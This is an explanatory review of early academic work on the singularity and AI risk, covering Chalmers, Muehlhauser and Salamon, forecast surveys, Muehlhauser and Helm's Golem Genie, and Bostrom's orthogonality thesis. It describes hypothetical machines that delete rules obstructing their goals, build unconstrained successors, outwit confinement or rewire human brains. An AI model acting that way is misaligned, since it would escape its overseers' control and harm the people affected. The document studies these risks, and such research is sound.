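The question is hard to answer partly because an outcome can be bad for us without being bad overall. Chalmers distinguishes subjective value, how good a future would be for a person and the people they care about, from objective value, how good it is that such a future comes about at all. He assumes that ending disease and poverty would be good and that destroying all sentient life would be bad. If machines subjugated us, that would be at least subjectively bad.

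Chalmers says that if machines replaced us completely, this would plausibly be subjectively bad, but that there is a case for calling it objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He does not say whether he accepts that case. Someone who accepted it might not count the end of humanity as an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's 2002 definition was not limited to human beings.

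### Choosing a machine's values

Chalmers asked which constraints on the design of AI would improve the odds of a good outcome. He distinguished internal constraints on the machine's makeup, above all its values, from external constraints on its situation and its dealings with us. As an external constraint, he recommended keeping early systems in a simulated world with little contact with ours, though he did not expect this to contain a superintelligence.

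One internal constraint is to build machines that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own. Chalmers thought such machines might be safer in responsible hands, and perhaps worth building first. But he expected somebody to create autonomous machines eventually, if only by emulating a brain, so he concentrated on the machines' values.

Much then depends on where the machine comes from. Human-based AI, in Chalmers's terms, is an enhanced human brain or an emulation of one. It would probably keep the basic values of the person it came from, though other values might change. An emulation that wants to survive, as its original did, could come to care more about emulations than about biological people. But we would at least understand its faults, and Chalmers advised trying this route first if possible. His reason was mainly human self-interest, because he thought the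 moral argument could go either way. A mind with ordinary human values might still be unsafe once it had far more than ordinary power, as in Bostrom's example of an upload that comes to dominate the world.

Chalmers thought it unrealistic to try to stop people from working on non-human-based AI, which would have whatever values its makers managed to give it. He suggested that it should value human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and much else that we value, such as scientific progress, peace and justice. Designers could give it the general aim of fulfilling human values, but it might do that by changing what we value. If it instead valued the same things we do, it might compete with us for them.

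A programmer might write the values in directly, for example as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are. If the machine learns or evolves, its designers have less control and can only reward or select for the behaviour they want. Chalmers found evolution particularly worrying, because systems that had evolved by maximising their own reproduction would not be especially likely to defer to another species. Good values would also have to last through many generations of redesign. In a crisis, a machine might have to build a powerful successor to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right.

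Chalmers thought a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. He wrote that if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. If it valued human life only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life, our chances would be "at best unclear". He gives little argument for these claims. A neutral machine might pursue its goals without harming us, and his closest explanation of why it would not is a remark in a later section that people and machines might compete for space and energy.

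Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute wanted designers to be able to prove that a machine, and every machine descended from it, would keep benign values. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first superintelligence to arise this way, but he considered the approach an ideal to aim for. He also proposed a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first machines have a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. This would help only if everyone capable of building such machines did the same. Chalmers acknowledged that financial, intellectual and military competition might lead people to ignore constraints that slowed them down, but he largely set that problem aside.

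### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Most of these precautions would be unnecessary if machines became morally better as they became more intelligent. Chalmers traces the disagreement about this to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that values are independent of reason, so a being could want anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes together with rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion", and we could presumably expect superintelligent machines to be benign.

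Chalmers mentions several ways this hopeful argument could fail. A machine might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have had in mind a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be brilliant at science and engineering without it. Even if intelligence influences values, it need not make them more moral. If the Kantian view is right, the outcome may also be harder to control, because later machines might reject as irrational the values we gave the first ones. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain.

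Hume's answer, a version of which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, implies only that intelligence will not correct bad values, not that such values are likely. Two people who agree with Hume could still disagree completely about the danger if one expected designers to get the values right and the other did not.

Kant's answer is also less reassuring than it first appears. If, as Chalmers allows, there is a case that replacing humanity would be objectively good, a supremely moral machine might find it convincing and act on it. Awret (2012) seems to have had something like this in mind in *Introduction*, his opening essay as guest editor of the symposium. He describes the self-improving programs of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as Kantian because they can rewrite their own values, and adds that they would remain Kantian even if they decided to rid the planet of sentient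 biological life. The physicist Frank Tipler was more hopeful. According to Awret, he argued that machines must be honest to produce good science. That may be true, but a machine could report its results honestly and still do terrible things with them.

### Commentators who worried about other things

Two of the commentators thought it a bad idea to spend much time on the singularity when other topics were more important. According to Chalmers, McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett named our dependence on the Internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if another matters more. He thought that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions about the environment.

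This modest claim is the closest Chalmers came to saying how much effort AI deserves. He did not deny that the environment or nuclear war was more important. He also admitted that the hundred people might not improve the outcome much, but he argued that nobody could judge this without much thought first. This argument is a good reason for a small initial investment in almost any neglected subject with very high stakes. It is an adequate reply to someone who wants people to stop discussing the singularity, but not to someone who already has a hundred people working on it and must decide what the next person should do.

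The economist Robin Hanson thought that existing institutions could deal with the danger. By Chalmers's account, he compared the conflict between humans and machines to the ordinary struggle for power between old and young. Legal contracts help to settle that struggle, since older generations pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers replied that humans might have too little to offer machines far more powerful than themselves, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He cited what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. In 2010 he had already warned that the machines' own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. Hanson's comparison would work better if the machines gained power slowly and needed the same courts to settle disputes among themselves, but Chalmers notes that even then they would need suitable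 motives.

Awret summarises Prinz's position as the view that we are doomed whether or not we are already uploads, but have nothing to worry about. Part of the explanation may be that Prinz, according to Chalmers, appears to share the psychologist Susan Blackmore's view that no deep fact makes a future person me, so special concern for my own future has no rational basis. Chalmers had some sympathy for this view but found the concern impossible to give up. The view would at most give me a reason not to fear my own death. I could still care about other people, or about projects that I want somebody to finish, and human extinction would end those too.

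The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed dealing with the danger by building an "AI Nanny", a machine slightly more intelligent than humans that would use surveillance to prevent an intelligence explosion or to delay one until people understood how to make it go well. In a passage that Awret quotes, Goertzel says that humanity might want such a machine as protection against AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He does not rank the three hazards, and, like Good and Bostrom before him, he also proposes AI as a remedy. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but was very risky, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, and somebody would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI before the nanny was ready.

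### The paper's effect on academic opinion

The symposium began at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Awret and Chalmers agreed that Chalmers's talk on the singularity would suit a special edition of the journal. The invited and submitted commentaries filled two issues. Awret, who as guest editor had an obvious interest in promoting the symposium, wrote that Chalmers was the first to give the subject a detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis.

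The list of contributors is better evidence. In 2010 Chalmers named only four academics who had discussed the subject: Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Chalmers later counted nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, a neuroscientist, a physicist and an economist among those who wrote the 26 commentaries. Bostrom and Hanson were again among them. Many contributors were sceptical, and Dennett wrote mostly about Chalmers's views on consciousness, but they were willing to discuss the idea in an academic journal. The Australian National University's entry for Chalmers's paper lists 427 citations, and according to the abstract there, the paper encouraged philosophers of mind to take the singularity and mind uploading more seriously.

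The paper did less to draw attention to the danger. In a 2016 reprint, the sections on how to secure a good outcome take up about nine pages, while those on uploading, consciousness and personal identity take up about seventeen. The commentators had similar interests. Chalmers counted about twelve articles mainly about whether AI or a singularity would happen, and six on consciousness or personal identity. Only three, by Goertzel, Hanson and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, were mainly about how to make it go well.

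## What evidence did the 2012 review offer that superintelligence could come this century?

Chalmers gave better than even odds on human-level AI before 2100, but he cared more about what would follow it than about when it would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gathered evidence on both questions in a short review chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". It appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), an academic collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues and published by Springer, directly after the editors' overview. Like most of the chapters, it came with a commentary by somebody else. The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's sceptical report.

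Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, had sketched the same case in an abstract of 2011, and the chapter opens in almost the same words. Muehlhauser, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, invited comments online while the chapter was under peer review. The finished version makes three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
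2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

The third claim turns on the goals such machines would have. Most of the chapter's evidence concerns the first two.

Muehlhauser and Salamon count a machine as AI only if it matches or exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, does not qualify because it could not do original science, even with a month's notice. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used.

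### Arguing from uncertainty

Muehlhauser and Salamon start by noting that forecasts are unreliable. Nearly everybody is overconfident, including professional forecasters, and AI researchers had made some famous mistakes. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. They argue that people still have to make predictions despite their ignorance, because a funder who refuses to pay for research on AI safety is already acting as though AI were far away.

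The review considers several ways of estimating a date and finds none reliable. Experts' predictions are often little better than laypeople's. The review, like Chalmers, treats hardware trends as an unreliable guide, except perhaps for brain emulation, which copies software that evolution has already written. The arrival of brain emulation may depend mostly on better microscopes, image processing and computers. It is also hard to measure how many human abilities machines have matched so far, because nobody knows how much each ability matters or whether progress will be steady. For example, someone extrapolating from an infant's progress in calculus might predict success in the year 3000, but the child could learn it in a spurt at 17.

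The most formal method is in a footnote. Suppose that every year somebody tosses a weighted coin to decide whether AI arrives, and that nobody knows the weighting. By 2012 the coin had come up "no" 56 times in a row, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference where AI research began. The last column of this table extends the same arithmetic to 2100:

| Chance of AI in any one year | Chance of 56 years without AI | Chance of AI between 2013 and 2100 |
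|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 57% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 8% |
| 0.0001% | over 99.9% | 0.009% |

The long wait makes the 10% coin very unlikely. But it favours the one-in-a-million coin over the 1% coin by less than two to one, and those two coins give very different probabilities for this century. Conclusions from the model therefore depend mainly on how likely someone thought each coin was beforehand. Muehlhauser and Salamon use the model only as a starting point, to be revised in light of other evidence.

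The review's other evidence includes a list of things that could slow progress and a list of things that could speed it up. Progress could slow if Moore's law (the steady rise in the number of components on a chip) ends, easy discoveries run out, society collapses, or people decide not to build AI. Chalmers and Hutter both thought the last of these the most likely. The possibility that easy discoveries run out resembles Thorstad's later objection to the proportionality thesis.

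There are seven possible accelerators:

- More hardware would let researchers run existing methods faster and try out more new ones.
- Better algorithms can do the same work with less computing. In 1997 the program Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and in 2003 Deep Junior did so with a hundredth of that.
- Larger collections of data had brought the biggest improvements in speech recognition and translation.
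- Psychology and neuroscience had already given AI some useful methods, including neural networks.
- The world's scientific output was growing. The number of publications rose by a third between 2002 and 2007.
- Employers would pay for machines that could replace workers more cheaply and reliably.
- Governments and companies might race to be first once AI looked achievable, since it could make a small group more powerful than a superpower.

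Some of these points rest on measurements, but only of inputs or of progress at narrow tasks. Deep Junior, for example, used far less computing power than Deep Blue, but it could only play chess. Muehlhauser and Salamon also do not weigh the accelerators against the brakes, so their lists explain why the date is uncertain but give little reason to expect an earlier or later one.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also thought AI research had already achieved more than outsiders realised. Their examples were Hutter's AIXI and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change would be useful. A simplified version of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a small poker game and Pacman from scratch. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a proof that an agent would be optimal in theory does not establish how much computing a useful approximation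 would need. They also relied on long quotations from each design's inventor to argue for its importance.

The 2012 review gives more weight to outcomes that can come about in several ways, as eyes have evolved along several paths, and says people tend to underestimate how likely these outcomes are. If there were five independent routes to AI, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 41%. But the routes are probably not independent, because a single unknown difficulty, such as getting a machine to learn as flexibly as a child does, could block most of them.

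Muehlhauser and Salamon think it misguided to be 90% confident either that AI will arrive within the century or that it won't. They call this claim reasonable but not scientific. A range from 10% to 90% would have included Chalmers and many people far more sceptical than he was. Still, anyone who is nearly certain that AI won't arrive within 88 years also needs evidence.

### What machines have over brains

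In Chalmers's argument, the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman machines depends on the proportionality thesis. Muehlhauser and Salamon add a list of advantages that a machine as able as a person might have from the start:

| Advantage | Their support for it | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware | The brain has 85–100 billion neurons and cannot easily grow, while a computer could fill a warehouse. In people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.35. | Measurements of brains, extended to machines by analogy |
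| Faster signals | Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less. | Measurement |
| Longer chains of reasoning | Neurons are too slow for rapid computations of more than about 100 steps in a row. | An estimate for brains, and known facts about algorithms |
| Copying | Anyone can copy software, including whatever it has learned. | Ordinary experience with software |
| Editing | Stimulating part of the brain can improve working memory. | Analogy |
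| Shared goals | Copies with the same goals would cooperate better than people do. | Analogy |
| Better reasoning | People are inconsistent and often act against their own plans. | Measurements of people, with an assumption about machines |

The argument from hardware is one of the weakest. The correlation of 0.35 between brain size and IQ means that size accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in IQ. Human brains are about 3.5 times as large as those of chimpanzees, but they are also organised differently, so the comparison can't show what size alone would do. And because Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence relative to resources, extra hardware gives a machine more power without making it more intelligent, as they admit in a footnote. This matters little for the danger, since power alone could make a machine dangerous.

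The evidence for editing is also indirect. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe the memory experiment as magnetic stimulation, although the title of the study they cite refers to direct current. Even if the treatment helps a living brain, an equivalent change might not help an emulated one. But researchers could test thousands of changes on copies of an emulated brain and keep the few that worked. Nobody can do this with human patients, and Muehlhauser and Salamon note that it would raise ethical concerns even with digital ones.

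The argument from copying is much stronger. Every new human engineer needs about two decades of education, but if one machine became 10% better than the others at earning money per dollar of hardware, its owner could replace all the others with copies of it. The pharmacy chain CVS already does something similar when it installs an improved ordering system in more than 4,000 shops. If software turns out to be the last obstacle, computers may by then be cheap enough to run thousands of AIs as soon as somebody has written the first.

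The advantage of shared goals is less certain because the copies' goals could diverge. Two emulations of the same person would agree about most things at first, but each might soon want the only available computer for itself.

Together, these advantages make it plausible that machines would do much more than people soon after matching them. To argue that machines would surpass humanity as a whole, Muehlhauser and Salamon rely mostly on Good's 1965 argument. They add a useful point from Hanson about bottlenecks. Suppose that machines do their share of the design work instantly while people do the rest at the usual speed. When machines can do half of the work, research goes twice as fast, and at 51% it goes 2.04 times as fast. Going from 98% to 99%, however, raises the speed from 50 times to 100 times. Progress could therefore seem unremarkable for a long time and then accelerate abruptly as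 machines took over the last human tasks. This assumes that people are the only bottleneck. In Thorstad's example, research would still have to wait for new chips even if machines did all the thinking.

McDermott had raised a mathematical objection. Some problems, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes, have solutions that are easy to check, but finding them seems to require enormously more computation as the problem grows. If that growth is unavoidable, as most computer scientists believe, no series of programs could keep solving ever larger problems of this type efficiently. McDermott concluded that the improvable methods in Chalmers's argument could not exist. Muehlhauser and Salamon accepted the mathematics but replied that an intelligence explosion requires only that machines vastly outperform people, who cannot solve all of these problems either. The reply seems right, though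 it leaves open how far machines would get before the problems became too hard for them as well.

The chapter is more cautious about speed than the previous year's abstract. Salamon and Bostrom judged the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid transition to be comparatively small. They also described earlier accelerations in economic growth. A few hundred thousand years ago, the human economy took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and now it takes ninety minutes. They acknowledged that this history shows only that the present pace of innovation need not last, not that AI will bring another acceleration.

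Muehlhauser and Salamon left out the history and declined to discuss how fast the transition would be. They gave no figure for "a good chance" or for "a substantial chance", so their evidence does not yield a probability of superintelligence this century. If the two chances were 20% and 50%, for example, the result would be 10%, but if they were 80% and 90%, it would be 72%. (Both calculations assume that the explosion also happens before 2100.)

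### Recommendations and Hanson's objection

Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend "differential intellectual progress", in which work on AI safety gets ahead of work on making AI more capable. They broaden Bostrom's term, "differential technological development", because some of the safety work would be philosophy or mathematics, such as the theory of how an agent should make decisions.

They expected other precautions to delay the danger at best. People trying to confine a superintelligence would have to outwit something much cleverer than themselves. A machine that only answered questions might be safer, but once one team had built it, other teams with weaker precautions might soon follow. They suspected that Goertzel's AI Nanny would be about as hard to build as a fully benevolent machine, because its makers would also have to specify exactly the right goals and keep them stable.

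The case for starting safety work early does not require a precise date for AI's arrival. Nobody knew how long the safety problems would take to solve, and AI might have arrived before they were solved even if it was decades away. But Muehlhauser and Salamon did not compare safety work with efforts against nuclear war or engineered disease. Their chapter discusses other disasters mainly as events that might delay AI.

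Hanson's commentary does not dispute the timing or the advantages of machines, because he thinks such details are mostly irrelevant. He argues that human capacities have grown at an accelerating rate, and that values have changed faster whenever capacities did. Older people therefore increasingly live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. To show how general the problem is, Hanson quotes the chapter's warning about machines with "descendants" in their place. He thinks it matters little whether our descendants are biological or whether their power comes from intelligence.

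Hanson calls the proposed remedy "value totalitarianism". Parents teach their children values, but we are often revolted by brainwashing that leaves a child unable to question those values. To control the values of all future machines, either every team would have to agree on the right ones, or the first successful team would have to stop the rest. This is a fair reading, since Muehlhauser and Salamon write that a benevolent machine with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating unsafe ones. Hanson doubts that the plan is feasible and fears the concentration of power it would require, but he concedes that it belongs among the responses people consider.

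Eden and colleagues printed no reply to the commentary, but Muehlhauser and Salamon answer Hanson's similar commentary on Chalmers in a footnote to their chapter. They argue that this conflict would differ from earlier ones because it might end in human extinction. This may not satisfy somebody who regards the machines as our descendants. Another difference is that children inherit brains much like their parents', which limits how far values can move in one generation. A machine built from scratch would have no such inheritance. Neither point answers Hanson's worry about power, which would remain even if the danger were exactly as Muehlhauser and Salamon described it.

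### The record of predictions

Muehlhauser and Salamon reported that few if any experts expected AI within five years, but that many expected it by 2050 or 2100. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Experts contradicted each other considerably, and their predictions looked the same as earlier ones that had already failed.

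Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everybody else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, attributes the mistake to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the details. The database had no column for expertise. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with that label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. As a result, five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

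Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 54% of predictions were for a date 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everybody else. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that the AGI researchers knew more.

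### The survey of 2012–13

A collection of published predictions overrepresents people who like to make them. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom instead sent the same questions to four groups. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming that no major disruption halted science. These are the median answers:

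| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

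The overall date for even odds, 2040, depends heavily on the AGI researchers, who supplied 42% of the replies and gave the earliest date. The most-cited authors are probably a better guide to opinion in the field, and their date was ten years later. The medians also exclude people who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for the 50% date, but 16.5% did for the 90% date, so the true median for the 90% date must be somewhat later than 2075.

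About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more replies. These gave no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to settle the matter. MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, judged that most such surveys suffered from rather strong sampling bias.

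Earlier polls suggest that the results depend heavily on who is asked and exactly what they are asked. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Fewer than a third expected this within twenty years. (The exact share is unclear, because the percentages Müller and Bostrom give add up to only 62 and may be numbers of people.) At a Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, about four in five participants thought that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

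Müller and Bostrom also asked about the step from human-level machines to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Assuming that human-level machines would exist at some point, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of this step within two years of their arrival and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors were more doubtful, at 5% and 50%. They therefore gave the second claim in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter roughly even odds over three decades and considered a rapid intelligence explosion unlikely.

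### The dates in newer surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. The respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

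| Year of survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, a trivial difference.

Opinion may have shifted even though the newest date, 2042, is almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's 2040, because the newer definition is more demanding. It requires a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, while Müller and Bostrom's required only typical human performance in most professions. People who expected the harder achievement by 2042 presumably expected the easier one sooner. AI Impacts also sampled people who had published at leading venues, so its date is better compared with the 2050 given by Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors than with the overall 2040.

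Between 2016 and 2024, the date researchers forecast for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier. If they had simply kept AI the same number of years away, the date would have moved from 2061 to 2069. So although an 18-year forecast also fits the old habit of placing AI 15 to 25 years away, progress in AI most likely changed their minds. This doesn't show that they forecast well, since nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. That it didn't arrive by 2022 is only weak evidence against people who had given it a 10% chance of doing so.

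The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than eight years of progress did. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to automate every occupation, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than when the question was about every task. Portfolio reports that the surveyors could not fully explain the gap. Only 10% of the people they invited had replied, and they thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Still, both dates fall before 2100. Muehlhauser and Salamon had said there was a substantial chance that such machines would arrive this century, and on either wording the median respondent in 2024 put that chance at 50% or more.

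A poll from October 2026 produced much earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when there would be a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% answered that it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Because the sample was small and the definition less demanding, it is unclear how much of the difference from AI Impacts's date reflects nearly two years of further progress. Respondents who thought such a system existed and those who did not were also disagreeing about what would count as one. Only about 6% thought that superintelligence already existed, and just over half believed that even human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

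## Why did the papers of 2012 expect a superintelligence to do harm?

Muehlhauser and Salamon's third claim, that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, depends on the machines' goals. Two other publications of 2012 focused on the question of goals. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, a colleague at the Singularity Institute, argued that people cannot yet state what they want precisely enough for a powerful machine to pursue it. Bostrom argued that intelligence would not lead a machine to correct a badly chosen goal, and that almost any goal could give it reasons to interfere with us.

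### The Golem Genie

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012; also titled *The singularity and machine ethics*), in the same Springer collection, replaces the word "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. It makes the change because people associate intelligence with good qualities, and so tend to expect a very intelligent machine to have those qualities too. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, for example, suggested that machines may be more moral than we are, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. But that pattern may come from human brains and societies, which a machine need not resemble.

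They then ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that promises to return in fifty years, when the reader must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce exactly, throughout the universe and for ever. If the reader has none ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anybody states to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what people tell it, with results nobody wanted. The genie has two important properties: "superpower", meaning that it achieves its goals by very efficient methods that people do not expect, and "literalness", meaning that it recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

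Muehlhauser and Helm remark that, in their story of a genie that is certain to come back, moral philosophy would suddenly be a larger and more urgent problem than climate change or nuclear war. This is their only comparison with other hazards. They do not claim that a real machine of this kind is equally certain to arrive, so the remark does not rank AI as the top risk.

Their main example is an order to maximise pleasure:

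1. The programmers have to define pleasure. Suppose they use the neuroscience of the time, which held that pleasure is not itself a sensation but a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations.
2. The machine looks for the most efficient way to produce this gloss. Instead of arranging enjoyable lives for people, it could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add the maximum gloss to everything they feel.
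3. It may be easier still to give everyone the same experience. The machine could alter our brains so that lying motionless on the ground is as pleasant as anything can be.

A machine that maximizes pleasure because its programmers told it to has done what they asked, but their instruction left out everything else that people care about. A broader definition of pleasure would not help. If it covers any reward signal, in a brain or in a computer, the machine might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds that each register the highest possible score. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot predict exactly what such a machine would do, but they argue that our dislike of worlds with maximum pleasure suggests that we value other things too.

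They test other instructions in the same way:

| Instruction | What the machine might do | Where the instruction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly | Without humans there is no human suffering |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want only to lie on the ground | Our present desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's |
| Obey rules that are separate from its goals | Delete the rules, or build another machine without them | The rules are obstacles to its goals |
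| Avoid harming humans, as one of its goals | Follow a faulty definition of "harm" or "human" | If "harm" means pain, the problems of defining pleasure return |
| Learn ethics from examples | Learn the wrong principle | The examples may share accidental features |

To illustrate the last row, they retell an anecdote about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well on the original photographs but badly on new ones. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

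Muehlhauser and Helm concede they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They leave many untested, including rule utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and invite readers to test these themselves.

A machine clever enough to redesign brains would probably understand what its programmers meant, but this would help only if its goal was to do what they meant. A tax lawyer who exploits a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended. Still, if a machine can understand our intentions, one part of the argument is weaker, because its designers might be able to define its goal in terms of those intentions instead of writing out a complete moral theory.

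### How well people know what they want

The chapter also draws on a 2005 psychology experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give him the other photograph instead. Very few men noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained a choice they had never made. One man said "I like her smile", although he had picked a woman with a solemn face.

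Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected can make up reasons in a similar way. When researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, he got up and left. His explanation, that he wanted a drink from the fridge, came from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word. Muehlhauser and Helm add that the smell of fresh bread, an unnoticed trace of a foul smell, or a feeling of being clean can significantly affect people's moral judgements. They also cite brain research suggesting that we value things through several systems at once, including one for deliberating about goals and another for repeating whatever worked before.

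This evidence supports the claim that people often misreport the reasons for their choices. It is less clear that they are equally mistaken about what matters most to them. A man who cannot say why he preferred a face after a few seconds may still know that he does not want to spend his life motionless on the ground. The Golem Genie argument relies on readers being able to recognise bad outcomes when they see them. But people can't give a definition that excludes all of the bad outcomes in advance.

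Muehlhauser and Helm recommend that a machine aim at the values we would have after reflection. People have desires about their desires. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she did not. A machine might therefore pursue what we would want if we knew more and had more of the desires we wish to have. Yudkowsky proposed something like this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition", which focuses on the wishes people would come to share. This approach would allow for moral progress and might remove some contradictions in our present values.

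But "if we knew more" needs as exact a definition as "pleasure" does, and a machine that takes its instructions literally would act on any mistake in the definition. Muehlhauser and Helm list several unsolved problems, including whose values to use, how to extrapolate them, whether different people's values would converge, and whether the machine would keep the result as it improved itself. They also ask how well our values would survive an imperfect extrapolation. Programmers have some room for error if a machine with roughly the right values would create a fairly good world, but almost none if every small mistake leads to something like a universe full of tiny contented minds.

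### Any goal with any intelligence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues more generally that an artificial mind could be much stranger than any human mind. It compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us but had almost identical brains compared with the full range of possible minds. Its examples of artificial minds are machines that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or maximise the number of paperclips.

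Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

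Bostrom's main argument for the orthogonality thesis depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine can use this skill to pursue any goal. Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have stronger desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also have nothing that resembles human beliefs and desires.

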